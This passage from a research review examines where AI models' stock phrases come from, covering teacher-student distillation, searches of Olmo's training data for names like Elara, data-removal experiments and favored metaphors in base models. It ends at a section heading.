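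Across seven datasets, including news summaries, medical summaries and general instructions, the classifier was right 51 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A classifier that instead used sequences of one to four words was right 44 to 68 percent of the time. (These figures come from the paper's table and differ by a few points from those in its text.) GPT-2 dates from 2019, before any of these teachers existed, so it must have picked up their habits from the fine-tuning data rather than in pretraining.

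The students in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments evidently inherited some of their teachers' wording as well as their sentence patterns. Wadhwa and colleagues emphasize that sentence patterns identify the teacher better than wording does, but their word-based classifier did nearly as well on several datasets and slightly better on one. Measuring how similar a student's text is overall to each teacher's hardly beat chance.

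Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, came closest to a fully crossed design. They fine-tuned small "student" models on answers to math problems from three teachers: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B. The students included Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and each learned from 1,000 answers. A second group of students consisted of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B.

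To see what the students had learned, the researchers compared students that had the same base model but different teachers. Some of the distinctive patterns were recognizable phrases.

| Teacher | Examples from its students |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | "Compute product", "Thus upper" (clipped sentences without a subject) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | "## Step 2", "Step 3: Apply" |
| Qwen3 8B | "First, let me", "Let me try" |

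The same kinds of pattern appeared in both groups of students, so a Mistral or Falcon base model trained on Qwen's answers began to write "let me" as Qwen does. This is good evidence that a phrase can pass from a teacher to students with unrelated bases, although the researchers list typical examples rather than rates per million words.

They also measured how far each student had moved toward its own teacher. They counted sequences of three to five parts of speech and calculated the distance between the student's typical counts and those of four possible teachers, before and after training. (The fourth, Gemma 3 27B, had taught none of the students.) The score is

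pull toward teacher = fall in distance to the true teacher − average fall in distance to the other three

A positive score means the student moved toward its own teacher more than toward the others. The table shows the part of the experiment where all nine combinations of base and teacher are available for the same set of math problems.

| Student's base | Taught by GPT-OSS-120B | Taught by Qwen3 8B | Taught by Llama 3.3 70B |
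|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.169 | 0.081 | 0.176 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.175 | 0.234 | 0.191 |

Every score is positive, and each of the 19 students in the full set moved furthest toward its true teacher. The teacher determined the direction of the change in every base model.

The size of the change depended partly on the base. Qwen3 moved the 3-billion-parameter student toward itself nearly three times as much as the 1.5-billion one, while Llama 3.3 moved both by almost the same amount. This looks like an interaction between teacher and base, but each score comes from a single training run, so the differences could be partly chance. The table also doesn't show that students move more toward a teacher from their own family, since the smaller Qwen base moved least toward the Qwen teacher.

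Jang and colleagues started with 24 students and kept only the 19 whose math scores improved. This may make inheritance look more reliable than it is, because the other five may have learned less from their teachers in other ways too. The labels also group "let me try" and "let me recall" as one pattern, which captures a habit of phrasing well but would miss a noun or name that a model often repeats.

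### How long inherited patterns last

Jang and colleagues tested whether later training removes patterns learned in SFT, using public checkpoints from thirteen models, including the OLMo 2 assistants at three sizes. OLMo 2's SFT data includes answers from GPT-4o. After SFT, all three models' sentence patterns were closer to GPT-4o's, relative to those of twelve other models, than their base models' had been. They remained closer after DPO and RLVR. The same was true of the other ten models and their teachers, on two sets of math problems.

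For OLMo 2, preference training may have helped preserve GPT-4o's patterns, because GPT-4o also graded the preference data. The result doesn't show how much each stage contributed, and GPT-4o wasn't the only source of the SFT answers.

Another round of SFT has a very different effect. Jang and colleagues took students they had already trained and fine-tuned each one on 800 answers from a new teacher. After 80 answers, their method identified the new teacher as the source for 29 of 36 students, and after 200 it did so for all 36. In a similar experiment with 1,000 answers, they then removed the new teacher from the list of candidates to see whether the method could still identify the old one. It identified the old teacher for 6 of 18 students, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

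So a few hundred new examples can hide a teacher's patterns that survive DPO and RLVR, which means the order of the data matters as well as its content. Olmo 3 Instruct went through two rounds of SFT with different teachers, and its current phrasing probably comes more from the second. If SFT can replace one teacher's patterns so quickly, it could presumably also replace those from pretraining, but experiments on these small students can't establish that for a model with a much longer training history.

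Student models also inherit only part of their teachers' style. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish three smaller models from the larger ones that had taught them. The classifiers were right 75 percent of the time for a student of Llama 3.1 8B, 78 percent for a student of Gemma 2 27B and 99.6 percent for a student of Mistral NeMo 12B, where guessing would score 50 percent. For the Mistral student, features such as length, layout and punctuation were enough for 99.3 percent accuracy, so it must differ from its teacher in something much more obvious than a few stock phrases.

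### One teacher or several

If models inherit a teacher's habits, training them on several teachers should dilute those habits. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested a version of this idea on Llama 3.1 Instruct at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They made new datasets by replacing the human answers to about 15,000 prompts with answers written by language models. In one dataset, every answer came from a version of Llama 3.1. In another, the answers came from a mix of four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon3 10B.

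After training, the researchers used Llama, as it was before the extra training, to calculate the perplexity of each model's answers. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability of a token, so a perplexity of 1.25 means a typical probability of 80 percent. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

| Source of the SFT answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.30 | 1.20 |
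| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Four small models | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

The table effectively crosses two models with three datasets. Within each row the two model sizes give similar results, but the source of the answers makes a large difference, especially when people wrote them. Both models belong to the same family, so the table doesn't show what would happen with base models pretrained on different text.

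Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that training on answers from several sources helps prevent a model's output from narrowing. The figures fit this conclusion, but the choice of models could also explain them. The single source was always a Llama model, and the judge was also a Llama model. The four-source answers may have scored as less predictable because three of the sources weren't Llama. Training on answers from Qwen alone, or Gemma alone, would separate the effect of using several sources from that of using non-Llama sources.

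Mixing teacher models should dilute habits that belong to one of them, such as Qwen's "let me", but not habits they share. Four teachers that all overuse "a testament to" would pass it on as reliably as one. If so, adding more teachers could make a model harder to recognize as the student of any one of them without making it sound much less like a chatbot.

### Crossings among released models

Two pairs of released models already form parts of a crossed design, with full post-training instead of a short round of SFT. Mistral 7B Instruct and Zephyr share a base model, and Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 Instruct share most of a post-training recipe. No published study appears to report phrase rates for both models in either pair.

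Measuring them would be easy, since anyone can download all four models. For the Mistral pair, the comparison should use the original Mistral 7B Instruct, because later versions started from updated base models. If a phrase is more common in Zephyr, researchers would also need to count it in Zephyr's SFT checkpoint to tell whether it came from UltraChat or UltraFeedback.

Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are a less exact match, because the Allen Institute adapted the recipe for OLMo 2. If a phrase were equally common in both, the recipe would be the more likely source, though similar web text in the two pretraining mixtures could also explain it. If the phrase were much more common in one, the base model would be the most likely source, but the changes to the recipe could also be the cause.

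Adding Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct to this pair fills three of the four cells, which is enough to estimate a recipe effect and a base effect, but not the interaction. In the invented table at the start, suppose that the rate for base B with recipe 1 were missing. Assuming no interaction, the estimate would be

120 × 16 ÷ 20 = 96 uses per million words

The estimate of 96 is close to the true value in the table, which is 100. If the true value had been 25, the calculation would still have given 96, and researchers could not have detected the error from the other three cells. Only Meta could fill the missing cell for the real models, so researchers who want to measure the interaction would do better to apply two open recipes, such as Zephyr's and Tülu 3's, to both Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2.

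## Searches for the phrases in the training data

In the swap experiments, the researchers chose the training data themselves. For a released assistant, they can search the developer's training data to find out where the phrases came from, counting how often each one appears at each stage of training.

A complete search needs the data from every training stage, which few developers publish. Anyone can search UltraChat and UltraFeedback for Zephyr's phrases, but a phrase missing from both could still come from the pretraining text of Mistral 7B, which, like Llama's, is not public. Pythia's pretraining text is public, but Pythia had no assistant training. Among the models discussed so far, only the OLMo family has both assistant training and public data for every stage. Companies can search their own data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search for "goblin" and "gremlin"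 in the SFT data of GPT-5.5, but nobody outside the company can repeat it.

### Counting at each stage

Pretraining text is too large to scan for every query, so researchers build an index first. Infini-gram, which Izzo (2026) uses in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it. All occurrences of "a testament to" are then next to each other in the index, so the program only has to find the first and the last.

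SFT data is small enough to scan directly. The replies matter more than the prompts, because developers usually train the model to reproduce only the replies. Preference data needs two counts:

lean = rate of the phrase in chosen answers ÷ rate in rejected answers

If the lean is 1, DPO doesn't directly train the model to use the phrase more, however often the phrase appears. Ettinger and colleagues found that a strong contrast between the two answers was critical for improving Olmo 3 with DPO, which also suggests that the differences matter more than the totals.

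RL data is the hardest to search because the model learns from answers it generates during training, and a released dataset may contain only the prompts and the material for checking those answers. Training could therefore reward a phrase thousands of times without the phrase appearing in the dataset.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for stock phrases. They first gave each of four models five prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Together they wrote 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words.

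Another GPT model then listed each story's first names, settings and professions. The researchers kept the words that at least two of the four models used and applied a statistical cutoff to select the most common. That left eleven core words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the professions keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor, and one place, the lighthouse. Of the stories, 88.3 percent contain at least one of these words, 51.2 percent contain "lighthouse" and 26.5 percent contain "Elias."

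They compared these stories with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and with fiction that a classifier picked out of Olmo 3's training data.

| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data | 52.7 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Novels | 2.7 |

Hamilton and Mimno chose the eleven words because they are common in the models' stories, so any other text was likely to contain fewer of them. That can't explain a 900-fold difference from novels. But the figure of 2,428 is an average over four models whose rates per million words differ widely.

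| Model | Elias | Mara | Elara | lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 48 | 3 | 9,012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10,752 | 0.5 | 153 | 3,868 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 899 | 10,718 | 110 | 1,328 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 893 | 85 | 6,626 | 1,959 |

All four models overuse the lighthouse, but their character names differ. Gemini tends to use Elias, GPT Mara and Olmo Elara, while Claude seldom uses any of the three. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models have probably been trained on preference data containing these words. That could explain why the models share the lighthouse, but not why the character names differ. The developers of Gemini, GPT and Claude haven't released the data that would settle the question.

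### Rare in the data, common in the output

Since only Olmo's training data is public, the fair comparison is with Olmo's own stories. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Olmo 3's stories | Stories ÷ post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,625.5 | 61 |
| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,958.7 | 194 |
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893.2 | 17 |
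| keeper | 14.7 | 10.0 | 713.5 | 71 |
| Mara | 8.7 | 21.7 | 84.8 | 4 |
| conductor | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

"Elara" is 90 times as common in the post-training fiction as in the pretraining fiction, and "Elias" is 13 times as common, so post-training is clearly the more likely source of these names. The evidence is much weaker for the setting. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training fiction, and "keeper" is rarer there than in the pretraining fiction. Pooling the words can mislead, because Olmo uses "conductor" less than novelists do.

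The pretraining figures may be too low because the classifier mistakes some nonfiction for fiction. In a test on equal numbers of fiction and nonfiction passages, it identified 98 percent of the fiction, but a quarter of the passages it labeled fiction were nonfiction. Nonfiction is much more common on the web, so these errors could lower the reported rates considerably. Even if the true rate of "Elara" in web fiction were ten times the reported one, it would be only 12 per million. Hamilton and Mimno also give no separate figures for midtraining, when Olmo 3 was first trained on conversations written for assistants.

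Within post-training, they counted the stories that contain at least one core word.

| Stage | Stories | Share with a core word |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| RL | 3,408 | 10.9% |

All three shares are above the human level. In 272,600 stories that people posted to a Reddit writing forum, at most 1.4 percent contain a core word. The rise from SFT to RL looks like a trail leading to the later stages, but it is a weak one:

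- SFT has so many more stories that it still holds about 70 percent of those with a core word.
- Judging by the totals, nearly all of the RL stories come from two sources. One is a set of prompts that combine several instructions, where 20.4 percent of the stories contain a core word. In the other, a general mix, only 1.9 percent do. The high RL figure may therefore have more to do with one set of prompts than with the stage.
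- For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers, so the lean is unknown. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, DPO had little direct reason to favor them.

Core words appear in only 3.8 percent of the stories across all three stages. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that models do not simply mimic the dominant patterns in their training data. Their figures rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which a model would use each word at its average rate in the training stories, but preference training might have amplified a rare choice.

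Another, more ordinary possibility is that the model is imitating the minority of stories in the data that answer prompts like "Write a story." A model learns which words follow a particular kind of prompt, and most of the stories answer other kinds. Many are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, where the characters already have names. Suppose that 2,000 of the 79,000 stories answered a bare request for a story, and 1,000 of those had a main character named Elara. The name would appear in 1.3 percent of all the stories, but a model that faithfully imitated its data would use it in half of its answers to such requests.

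These numbers are invented, but Hamilton and Mimno did find the core words concentrated in clusters of generic fiction. Someone could check this by sorting the training stories according to how much freedom the prompt left and counting again, since the data is public and the researchers released the identifiers of the stories with core words.

### The safest stories

Hamilton and Mimno offer a different explanation. Several topics in the post-training stories include adult content or crude humor, which Olmo 3 rarely writes unprompted. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from such material and from copyrighted characters, toward the "safest" stories left in the data. A story about a widowed lighthouse keeper would fit that description. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

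Others have described the result more confidently. *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (Dellinger, 2026) introduces the paper as an answer to a mystery and says the pattern might be related to safety guardrails. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) calls the work an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. The counts only identify documents that contain the words, which is much weaker evidence than an attribution would need.

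The data slightly supports the safety idea. The source with the highest share of stories containing core words, 22.8 percent, is based on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts about safety. But that source has only 101 stories, so the share amounts to about 23 stories.

Two other studies, however, suggest that DPO on Olmo's preference data makes models less cautious. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that it made models more willing to answer harmful requests. In one group of pairs, the chosen answer was a crude fan-fiction scene and the rejected answer was a polite refusal. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 Instruct increased during SFT and decreased during DPO. If training does push Olmo toward harmless stories, SFT therefore seems more likely to be the stage responsible,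 even though core words are denser in the DPO data. But neither study examined what a model writes when the user asks for nothing in particular.

### Sentence patterns in the pretraining data

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) searched for grammatical patterns instead of words and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, they define templates as sequences of parts of speech that recur across a collection of texts. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both fit the template "article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun".

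"Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text" labeled the parts of speech in a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma and listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six labels. Of the templates (repeated part-of-speech sequences) in the output of OLMo-7B Instruct, 75 percent were on the list, compared with 34 percent of randomly chosen sequences that weren't templates. (The abstract gives 76 and 35 percent.) The templates were much more common in Dolma, with a median rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the other sequences.

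OLMo learned the templates early in pretraining. By the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, phrases that fit the templates had an average perplexity of about 200, compared with about 500 for other six-word sequences. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the model learned most templates directly from pretraining text, and that neither fine-tuning nor training on human preferences overwrites them.

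The comparison with random sequences makes this result look stronger than it is. Shaib and colleagues chose the templates for their frequency in OLMo's output, and the most frequent patterns in almost any English prose will also be frequent on the web. The most common patterns in human movie reviews would have been a better control.

It is also unclear how many of the templates OLMo overuses. Its summaries of movie reviews contain at least one template 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for human summaries, but OLMo's are nearly eight times as long. Per word, the rates are almost identical, at 0.041 for OLMo and 0.040 for humans. For news, OLMo's rate per word is about double the human rate.

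The study shows that patterns from pretraining survive fine-tuning. It doesn't compare their rates in the base model and the assistant, so post-training could still have made them more common. Wadhwa and colleagues found that small models picked up their teachers' sentence patterns, which suggests that SFT can make such patterns more common.

The two searches are compatible because they used different standards. Shaib and colleagues asked whether a pattern is among the common ones in the pretraining text, while Hamilton and Mimno asked whether a word is common enough in that text to explain its rate in the output. One of the Gemini stories begins "The lighthouse at the edge of the world". Any model would learn its grammar, three nouns joined by two prepositions, from ordinary English on the web, but the choice of a lighthouse is unusual.

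A reasonable hypothesis is that pretraining supplies the sentence patterns and post-training selects the names and nouns to put in them. The base model would already have learned the names too, since at 1.2 uses per million words, a billion words of web fiction contain about 1,200 mentions of Elara. The base model might also produce some of these names disproportionately often, but a search of the text can't show whether it does.

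### From frequency to influence

Frequency in the training data does predict some model behavior. Language models often accept "A has a sibling named B" more readily than the same fact with the names reversed. In a study described by Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, Yuan He's team at Oxford counted names in the pretraining dataset Dolma and found that this preference followed how often the names appeared.

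Izzo measured the connection more generally, using Pythia and its public training text. If a base model only reproduced its data, it would predict

probability of the next token = count of (context + next token) ÷ count of the context

Izzo compared the models' predictions with these ratios on a sample balanced between short and long contexts and between rare and common ones. The match was almost perfect in about 20 percent of cases, but many other predictions were far off. The match was especially poor for common contexts that can continue in many ways. "Her name was" is presumably one of these, so a count of the names that follow it in the training data would be a poor guide to what even a base model writes next.

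A model can also assign a high probability to a phrase that does not appear in its training data. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) collected six-token sequences on technical topics, such as genetics and cryptography, in which Pythia had given each token a probability of at least 90 percent. Only 41 percent of the 4,701 sequences appeared word for word in the training text. The true share may be higher, because the search tool split text into tokens differently from Pythia and could have missed some matches. The lack of an exact match also does not prove that the training data had no influence on a phrase.

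Finding a phrase in the training data doesn't prove that the data taught the model to use it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that math made up 4.8 percent of the SFT examples and 7.7 percent of the preference data in a sample of OLMo's post-training data, yet the model solved only 8.5 percent of a set of grade-school math problems. The phrase may also appear alongside the real cause. If stories about Elara are also gentle, rural and neatly resolved, a model could learn that kind of story from thousands of documents and use her name because it fits.

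A phrase can appear in training data because a model already overuses it, as happened with ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality.

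OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. But developers reuse answers from earlier models as training examples, so some of those mentions may have come from models that already used the word often. A search of the SFT data alone would have made that data look like the origin. The comparison of rewards revealed an earlier cause.

### Removing the examples and retraining

The direct test of influence is to change the data, train again and count the phrase in the new model's output. Such tests have worked for some behaviors. Goodfire planted mentions of goblins in preference data, and after DPO the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, even in unrelated contexts. Goodfire's method then located the planted data and removed the effect. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, removing 30,000 of OLMo 2's 378,000 preference pairs and repeating DPO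 reduced compliance with harmful requests by 63 percent. Leaving out all answers from the four worst of the 20 models that had written the data reduced it by 84 percent. Stock phrases may not respond to data removal in the same way as compliance with harmful requests.

In the closest test on a stock phrase, filtering the training data failed to remove it. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied several habits of Olmo 3, including its tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid. They started from the checkpoint after midtraining and ran a small, low-compute version of SFT on about 25,000 examples. Only about 0.2 percent of these combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". They used several methods to rank all the examples by their likely influence on the habit, then removed the top 10 percent and retrained. The retrained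 model validated feelings as much as the one trained on all the examples.

Deleting every bold marker from the training examples did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either. Training on coding problems alone still produced most of the habits studied, though bold text and validation of feelings were less prominent.

Rosser and Lee suspect that midtraining had already taught the model to act as an assistant, and that almost any SFT data brings out the whole character, including its habits. This fits a second experiment, in which they started from the checkpoint before midtraining and found that removing 10 percent of the examples was somewhat more effective, especially against "your feelings are valid".

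The test is limited evidence about phrases. Its SFT run used 1 percent of the real data and trained a small set of added weights. The ranking methods were designed to find broad influence, and one used a judge instructed to ignore a document's topic, so the removed tenth may not have included every example with the phrase. Deleting every example that contains the exact phrase would be a simpler test.

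No published study appears to have done this for "Elara". It would mean repeating Olmo 3's post-training in at least three versions:

1. One without any story that contains the name.
2. One without an equal number of other stories, picked at random, to show how much the model changes when it simply has fewer stories to learn from.
3. One in which another name, such as Harriet, replaces Elara everywhere.

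The third version is the most informative because it changes only the name in the stories. If the new model wrote about Harriet, it must have learned the name from the examples. If it still wrote about Elara, the name must have come from somewhere else, such as midtraining.

Counting Elara alone would not be enough, because another name could take her place. Mozo Quesada and colleagues saw this happen with prompts. When they gave models a list of banned names, the stories converged on new ones. They measured the repetition without any list, as the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name:

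collision probability = sum of c × (c − 1) over all names ÷ (N × (N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of named characters. The average across their 20 models was 7.3 percent with ordinary prompts. If deleting the Elara stories removed the name but left Olmo's collision probability unchanged, those stories would explain why the model chose Elara, but not why it keeps choosing the same name.

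## Tests of what the base model already contributes

If Olmo 3 would overuse another name once every story about Elara was removed, the base model may be part of the reason. It could already favor a few answers before post-training starts, because of its architecture or the text it learned from. Tests on base models provide the best evidence for this, and therefore against attributing stock phrases entirely to the training recipe.

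### Different networks, same text

Testing the effect of network design requires comparing designs trained on the same text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained Pythia's Transformer design and two others, Mamba and RWKV, which keep a running summary of the text so far instead of using attention to look back at it. They trained six copies of each design with different random seeds. For each seed, the three designs received the same web text in the same order and used the same tokenizer. Together with older Pythia and GPT-2 models, these gave more than 1,400 checkpoints.

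The researchers took more than 110,000 words from sentences on the web and recorded how probable each checkpoint made the word, given the words before it. They then tested how well a simple sum predicts these figures:

log probability of a word ≈ a + b × F + c × G + d × S

F is the logarithm of the word's overall frequency, G is the logarithm of its probability given the four words before it (based on counts in a large text collection), and S measures how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. The constants a, b, c and d differ between checkpoints.

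This sum explains up to 98 percent of the variance in a model's word probabilities, but that peak comes early in training, when a model has learned little beyond which words are common. The share explained then falls, though it stays above 50 percent even for the largest models. The newly trained models provide more direct evidence on network design. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, their word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not the models shared a design.

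The small design differences between Llama, Mistral and OLMo are therefore unlikely to explain their different phrases. All three are Transformers, and even a Transformer and a recurrent network make similar predictions when trained on the same text, as the comparison of Pythia and RWKV in *TokenPrint* also suggested. "A testament to the" is only four words long, so any of these designs could presumably learn it from the training text.

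The results are less informative about overuse. A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14 percent of the variance unshared (1 − 0.93²), and stock phrases make up so little of any text that their rates could still differ greatly. The probabilities are also for words people wrote, not words the models would have chosen. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, with at most 169 million parameters, and had no assistant training. The three quantities also don't explain why model families differ. The fit hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues took their word counts from a different text collection, so the sum of the quantities mostly reflects English in general.

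*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a design change in a much larger model, replacing the attention mechanism in three quarters of Olmo 3 7B's layers with a recurrent one and otherwise keeping the pretraining close to the original. The hybrid needed 35 percent fewer tokens to predict web text as well as Olmo 3 did, so the design affects how efficiently a model learns. Its Instruct version used the same Instruct SFT and DPO data as Olmo 3's, although the reasoning data before that differed slightly. Counting stock phrases in the two assistants would be a good test of whether design affects those phrases in a model of realistic size.

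Two other comparisons suggest a larger role for architecture, but neither is strong evidence. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, measured how far a model concentrates its predictions on a few tokens:

concentration = 1 − H ÷ log V

Here H is the entropy of the predictions and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A score of 0 means every token is equally likely, and 1 means the model gives all the probability to one token. On ordinary prompts, a Mamba2 model averaged 0.67 and three Transformers averaged 0.34. A model with more concentrated predictions might well repeat itself more. But the Mamba2 model had 2.7 billion parameters and the Transformers had 27 to 70 billion, the Mamba2 model was trained on different text from the Transformers, and the Transformers were instruction-tuned. Any of these differences could have affected the scores.

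*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) measures something closer to stock phrases. Vicentino trained two small models on the same children's stories. One wrote from left to right, like all the assistants in this report. The other was a diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in, beginning with the words it predicts most confidently, wherever they are. Of 1,000 stories by the left-to-right model, 99.8 percent began with "Once", and only 3.3 percent had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4 percent for the diffusion model.

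Vicentino attributes the difference to the way the models generate text. However, the diffusion model also ran with a repetition penalty and a higher starting temperature, and each kind of model was trained only once. The diffusion model also still used the stock phrase, since one of its stories has "Once upon a time there were two best friends" after two lines of dialogue. Writing from left to right may help explain why assistants share openings, but it can't explain why the phrases of Llama, Mistral, Zephyr and OLMo differ, because all four generate text this way.

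### A favorite metaphor for time

The evidence that stock phrases come from pretraining text is stronger. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models learn their favorite answers in pretraining and that post-training only reveals or magnifies them.

One test used the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind* and collected 50 answers to each from the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. After SFT, the average similarity between a model's answers was already 0.79 and 0.81 for two sizes of Olmo 3, and the later stages added at most 0.04. The queries that drew the most uniform answers after SFT mostly still did after DPO and RLVR.

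For Tülu 3, the later stages mattered more. Its two sizes scored 0.71 and 0.73 after SFT, and DPO raised these scores to 0.80 and 0.82. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72 if they respond to the same prompt. By that rough standard, Tülu 3's answers had hardly converged before DPO. The comparison leaves out the base models, so it can't show whether SFT caused the similarity in Olmo 3 or exposed a similarity already present in the base model.

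Fortier and colleagues therefore ran their own SFT on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset that contains no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors written by Claude in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used an image that might influence the results, so the model could learn the format from them but not which image to choose.

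They then prompted the trained model for 100 metaphors on each topic. One image dominated for four of the five topics: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. The metaphors for hope were more varied. A different format, "Like [image], [topic] is", produced similar results, though less consistently. Since the SFT examples contained none of these images, the model had probably learned the associations in pretraining.

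Next, the researchers added one metaphor about each test topic to the training data. Each run used the model's most frequent image for the topic, its second most frequent, its sixth, or an absurd one about food, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". After training on the most frequent image, the model used it in 48 to 92 percent of answers, depending on the topic. It used the sixth in only 1 to 12 percent and adopted none of the food images.

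Those runs trained a small set of added weights. The researchers repeated the first and last conditions while training all the model's weights, with these results:

| Topic and favorite image | Format only | One example of the favorite added | One food example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
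| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

*(Percentages are the share of answers that use the favorite image.)*

The model again produced no food metaphors, but the food examples still changed its answers. For nostalgia, the share of photograph metaphors fell from 79 to 32 percent after the researchers added a cupcake metaphor. The model apparently switched to other images instead of copying the cupcake. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance, although the 47-point drop is large.

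Repetition could overcome the model's resistance to food metaphors. The model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when the researchers put five to seven copies of it in the data, but not when they put in one. Training went through the data 14 times before the tested checkpoint, so five to seven copies amount to 70 to 98 exposures, and one copy amounts to 14.

### Favorites in untrained assistants

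The last experiment in the study involves no post-training, so Claude's examples can't have influenced it. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the beginning of a sentence to complete, such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The answers to this plain prompt were fairly varied, and one compared time to a rubber band. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, as if an assistant were answering a user, each model clearly produced certain answers more often than others.

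| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 3 7B base | Qwen3 8B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

On doubt and language, base models from three developers have the same most common answer, so pretraining could give model families the same stock phrases without a shared recipe. On time, Llama's most common answer differs from that of the other two, so base models could also contribute to differences between families. But the most common answers on time make up an unusually large share of the total. On the other topics, they make up only 16 to 56 percent.

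The favorites also depend on the prompt. In another version, the researchers listed three metaphors before asking for one about time. After three well-known comparisons, such as life as a rollercoaster, Llama's base model chose a river 82 percent of the time and a thief 17 percent. After three less conventional ones, it chose a river 27 percent of the time, and 71 percent of its answers were spread across 26 other images. With examples about nature, it chose images like mist and seeds more often. The model had learned several answers, including clichés, and tended to give a cliché when the prompt contained them.

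This could explain why Llama's largest base model stayed close to human style in the register tests by Milička and colleagues, where the prompts did not call for an assistant. A base model that can write like an assistant may therefore not do so in most of its text.

Like the earlier count of river metaphors in finished models, the SFT runs and the base-model tests have no human baseline. They show that base models produce some phrases more often than others, which must be true if base models supply the stock phrases, but they don't measure how often the models use those phrases compared with people.

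### Does SFT only reveal what is there?

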